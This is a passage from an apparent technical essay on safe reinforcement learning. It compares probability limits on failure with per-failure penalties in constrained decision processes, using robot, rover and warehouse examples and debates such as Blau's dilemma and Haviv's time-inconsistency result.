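The amount of randomness can be small. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that the number of constraints bounds how much randomness an optimal policy needs over any trajectory. Geibel and Wysotzki searched only for deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable. In the example, that restriction would leave only the safe policy. But banning randomness achieves less when the agent makes many small choices. A robot that passes 1,000 corners in a shift, and adds 0.0001 to its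 risk whenever it cuts one, can reach a tolerance of 0.01 without randomness by cutting 100 of them.

A defender can reply that a limit is meant to determine which policies are permissible, not which is best. A designer who wants more safety can keep the limit and also subtract a penalty K for each failure. The reckless policy is then worth 10 − 0.1K, so for any K above 40 the robot always runs the safe one. If the designer sets K too low, the limit still keeps the failure probability to 0.01. This is a good reply, but it requires the designer to choose K, a number that the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

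### When a free forecast lowers the reward

An agent that maximises expected reward never loses by learning something for free before making a decision. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that this is because the agent can ignore the information. But Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a chance constraint gave information a negative value and made perfect information worth even less than an imperfect sample.

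Suppose a robot must choose between two routes, and may not choose at random. The fast route earns 10 but is icy with probability 0.1, and the robot always fails on ice. The slow route earns 6 and is safe. The probability of failure may be at most δ = 0.1. Without a forecast, the robot may take the fast route, because its probability of failure there is exactly 0.1. Now suppose the robot hears a forecast, and the limit applies to the probability of failure given that forecast. After a reliable warning of ice, the robot would fail on the fast route with probability 1, so it must take the slow one.

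| Forecast | Average reward | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 |
| Warns of half of all icy days, no false alarms | 9.8 | 0.05 |
| Warns of every icy day, no false alarms | 9.6 | 0 |

In the second row, the probability of ice on a day without a warning is still about 0.053, which is within the limit. The imperfect forecast is therefore worth −0.2 and the perfect one −0.4, which is Blau's pattern. Letting the robot choose at random would reduce both losses slightly but not remove them.

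The perfect forecast lowers the reward by 0.4 points per trip and prevents 0.1 failures per trip, a loss of 4 points for each failure prevented. Anyone who thinks a failure is worse than losing 4 points should welcome the forecast, and its value looks negative only because the calculation leaves out the failures. Still, an operator who is paid by the delivery has a reason not to install an ice sensor, so a regulator who imposes this kind of limit may have to require the sensor separately.

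The paradox disappears if the limit applies to the average risk over all days, before any forecast. The robot may then ignore the warning and take the fast route every day, for the same 10 points and the same risk as before. A forecast can also increase the robot's reward. With δ = 0.05, a robot without a forecast has to take the slow route and earns 6 points, while one with a perfect forecast can earn at least 9.6.

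But this version of the limit lets a robot drive onto ice even when the forecast predicts it, because most days are dry. The robot does so because a failed trip still earns 10. If failed trips earned nothing, the perfect forecast would raise the average reward from 9 to 9.6. Changing the reward for failure doesn't always remove the dilemma, though. Suppose that failed trips earn nothing but the robot fails on only one icy trip in five. The fast route then earns an average of 8 on an icy day, still more than the slow one, but its failure probability of 0.2 is over the limit of 0.1. Applying the limit after a perfect forecast therefore lowers the average reward from 9.8 to 9.6.

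Blau's paper started a dispute in *Management Science* that lasted more than a decade. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), Charnes and Cooper challenged the dilemma and complained that Blau had only sketched the wider philosophical objections. Hogan, Morris and Thompson sided with the critics of chance constraints in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), which compared these constraints with models that let the decision-maker correct a bad outcome later at a cost. They called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with the necessary care. In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983), Charnes and Cooper answered that Hogan, Morris and Thompson had analysed their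 own small example wrongly. Hogan, Morris and Thompson replied in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this objection was a side issue and did not affect their conclusions.

In 1985, Jagannathan tried another way to resolve Blau's dilemma, by giving the decision-maker a utility function under which information never has negative value. In a 1987 response, LaValle objected that this produces a different problem and so doesn't refute Blau. The two-route example supports this objection, because a penalty and a limit can lead to the same route but give a forecast different values. If a penalty of 30 per failure replaces the limit of 0.1, and failed trips earn 10 again, the robot still takes the fast route without a forecast, since that route now scores 10 − 3 = 7 against 6 for the other. But a perfect forecast raises its score from 7 to 9.6, whereas under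 the limit it lowered the reward. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, published in the same issue as LaValle's response, used a numerical example to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information in terms of chance constraints.

A fixed probability threshold violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that a preference between two options should not change when each is mixed with the same third option. Suppose that on an icy day the fast route exceeds the limit and the slow route does not, so the slow route is preferred. If each option is mixed with a 90% chance of taking the fast route on a dry day, both mixtures fall within the limit, and the preference reverses because the mixture with the icy fast route earns more. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives an environment in which a constrained Markov decision process violates both independence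 and continuity, the axiom that excludes sudden jumps in preference like the one at the threshold δ. Maximising an expected reward satisfies both axioms, so no single reward can reproduce these preferences in general.

### Plans that look wrong after the news

A limit that applies only at the start can also produce a plan that the agent would reject later. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy under a constraint may violate Bellman's principle of optimality, by which an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it leads to. Conditional value at risk is time-inconsistent in a similar way.

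Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) set out Haviv's example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. An agent may spend at most 0.125 of its time in bad states on average. With probability 0.5, it is sent to a region where it earns nothing and spends 0.2 of its time in bad states. Otherwise it chooses between a region that pays $10 per step and one that pays $20 per step but puts it in bad states 0.1 of the time. An agent that started at this choice would take the $20, since 0.1 is within the limit. An agent that started one step earlier may not, because its average would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. It has to choose the $10 region to offset the time it would have spent in bad states had it been sent to the first region, even though it already knows that it wasn't.

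Chong and colleagues show that the agent's choice is still optimal for a modified problem, in which the limit has shrunk to 0.05 by the time it chooses. They accept that this may not satisfy Haviv, and they add an example in which the limit loosens. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time. If they don't win the lottery and live carefully, they are broke 20% of the time. If their chance of winning is one in 100, they could squander everything after a win and stay broke for good, and the overall average would still be only 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208.

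A limit on failure probability has the same gap, which matters more for catastrophes than in Haviv's original case. If a power cut occurs in one shift out of 2,000, a tolerance δ of 0.001 permits an otherwise safe robot to fall down the stairs in every power cut. The limit doesn't constrain the robot's behaviour in any situation rarer than δ, provided that failures in other situations leave enough of the tolerance unused.

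Ho and colleagues call one consequence "stochastic self-destruction". Their rover has to choose between two tunnels, and its expected cost may be at most 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks do 10 units of damage. A sensor that is right 80% of the time then reports rocks, which raises the expected cost of tunnel A to 8. The optimal policy still enters tunnel A, because a favourable report would have lowered the expected cost to 2, and the average of 8 and 2 meets the limit. In half of its runs, the rover therefore exceeds the limit after seeing the report, although tunnel B would meet it. Recalculating after the report isn't a good solution either. In a simplified version, the original plan earns 12 on average and choosing tunnel B at once earns 10, but a rover that plans for tunnel A and switches after a report of rocks earns less than 10.

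Haviv's remedy was to require every possible path to meet the limit. Chong and colleagues point out that no policy can do this in Haviv's example, because chance may send the agent to the region with 0.2. They recommend constraining only the consequences of decisions, which would leave that region out of the constraint.

Ho and colleagues instead require that, after every history the agent may encounter, the expected cost so far plus the expected future cost stay within the limit. The rover then has to avoid tunnel A after a bad report. If any policy meets this requirement, there is an optimal policy that never randomises. The requirement would also rule out the 10% mixture of the safe and reckless policies, because once the robot has drawn the reckless one, its failure probability is 0.1.

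*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) ignores past costs and limits the expected future cost after every reachable history, with a threshold that depends on the current state. An agent then needs memory. In one of the paper's examples, two starting states lead to the same third state, where the agent can earn 1 point at a cost of 1. The first starting state has a limit of 0 and the second a limit of 1. A policy without memory must always decline the point, while one that keeps track of the starting state can take it half the time. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. When memory is allowed, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, with small violations of the limits.

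A limit that applies after every history can be impossible to meet. A robot that has begun to skid may have a 50% chance of crashing whatever it does, so a limit of 0.01 at that point would rule out every policy under which the robot could skid. Chong and colleagues advise applying the limit wherever some available action meets it and requiring the safest action everywhere else. Blau's dilemma would remain, because this limit also applies after the forecast. The designer still has to choose between a limit that may let the robot knowingly drive onto ice and one that may make the operator prefer not to know about the ice. For catastrophes, the operator's reluctance to know is probably the lesser problem, because a rule requiring sensors can correct it.

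### A price instead of a limit

A penalty of K per failure avoids all of these difficulties. Every reduction in risk raises the agent's score, free information cannot lower it, and a plan that was optimal at the start remains optimal later. However, the designer gives up control over the level of risk. In the example of the safe and reckless policies, the robot always chooses the safe policy if K is above 40, but if K is 39 it always chooses the reckless one and fails ten times as often as the tolerance of 0.01 allows.

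At exactly 40, all mixtures of the two policies score 6, the same kind of tie as in the earlier driving example and in the monitoring problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to believe that one can find the best multipliers, add them to the reward and solve the result as an ordinary problem. A constrained problem may have no optimal policy without randomness, although an ordinary problem always does.

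Geibel and Wysotzki's method implies a penalty for failure, although they refused to put a numerical value on a deadly explosion and objected that a penalty leaves the size of the risk unknown. They show that if value and risk have the same discount factor, maximising ξ × value − risk gives the same optimal policies as adding a reward of −1/ξ for entering a failure state. Their grid-world search stopped at ξ = 0.64, which would correspond to a penalty of about 1.6, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. The implied penalty depends on the risk tolerance the designer chooses and on the rewards available.

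Equal tolerances can therefore imply very different prices. Suppose that in a second warehouse the reckless policy earns 100 instead of 10. The implied price of a failure there is 94/0.1 = 940, compared with 40 in the first. If the owner of both warehouses could transfer the first one's tolerance of 0.01 to the second, the first would lose 0.4 points per episode and the second would gain 9.4, while the expected number of failures would stay the same. Supporters of a price can fairly say that forbidding this transfer is wasteful. Workers in the second warehouse, whose risk would double, can answer that the limit exists to prevent such transfers. Their answer is the best argument for a threshold, and it depends on a judgement about whether one person's safety may be traded for another's.

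A large enough penalty K for failure can guarantee that the best-scoring policy meets a probability limit δ. Let D be the best reward without constraints minus the best reward of a policy that never fails. A policy with failure probability p can match the safe policy's score only if Kp is at most D, so setting K = D/δ guarantees that p is at most δ. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves a version of this for limits on the probability that a cost exceeds a set level. In the example, K would be 4/0.01 = 400. This penalty is stricter than the limit. A third policy with a reward of 8 and a failure probability of 0.006 would meet the limit but score only 5.6, less than the safe policy's 6.

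If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, D is at most 1, so the designer can set K = 1/δ without knowing D. The agent then maximises R − p/δ, where R is its reward, p is its risk of failure and δ is the tolerance. It never prefers a policy whose risk exceeds δ to one with no risk, and even below δ it accepts extra risk only in return for extra reward. This combines the main advantages of a penalty and a limit, provided that a risk-free policy exists and training finds the optimum. The second condition is hard to meet when δ is tiny. With a tolerance of one in a billion, the penalty for failure is a billion times the largest reward, and the standard guarantees for learning algorithms weaken as the range of scores grows.

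The effect of a penalty also depends on the training method. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests nine fixed penalties, from 0 to 1, for entering lava on the way to a goal. With one version of the algorithm, which adds the penalties to the reward before comparing the agent's attempts, even the smallest nonzero penalty, 0.01, reduced visits to the lava almost to the minimum. Another version compares the attempts separately on reward and on each penalty, then combines the results. With this version, the agent reached the goal more often, but when it also faced a battery penalty, it visited the lava more often than with the first version at penalties of up to 0.5. A designer who sets only the penalty therefore still has to measure the resulting risk.

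### Who sets the tolerance, and for how many episodes

Geibel and Wysotzki let the user choose the threshold, as do most papers in this literature. Aviation has established figures, such as the limit of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per mission that Butler and Finelli described for flight controls. At ten million missions a year, a limit of 10⁻⁷ allows an average of one failure a year, and a limit of 10⁻⁹ allows an average of one a century.

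A designer can also derive the per-shift limit from a limit on the total probability, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 shifts. If 100 warehouse robots each work one shift a day for ten years, keeping the probability of any fall below 1% requires a limit of about one in 36 million per shift. If the owner doubles the fleet, the expected number of falls doubles, although every robot still meets the per-shift limit. A single limit for the whole fleet prevents this, but each new robot then reduces the probability of a fall allowed for the others.

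Some online services already manage failures as a shared total. Gan and Mandal describe how the services' operators continuously monitor an "error budget" and may freeze new releases or work on reliability once it runs out. This works when failures are frequent enough to count. If a robot fleet had a budget of 0.01 falls in ten years, a single fall would be 100 times the budget, so the fleet's operator would have to respond to near misses instead.

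The person who sets δ may also not be the person at risk. In the first example, the warehouse owner gains 0.4 points per episode from the reckless policy, while whoever works at the foot of the stairs bears the extra risk of one in 100. An owner who chose the penalty for a fall could set it low enough to justify almost any policy. A limit set by someone else is harder to evade, and people who disagree about how bad a fall is may still agree on how often falls should be allowed. A regulator can also compare a fleet's record with a limit without knowing what the owner earns from each delivery.
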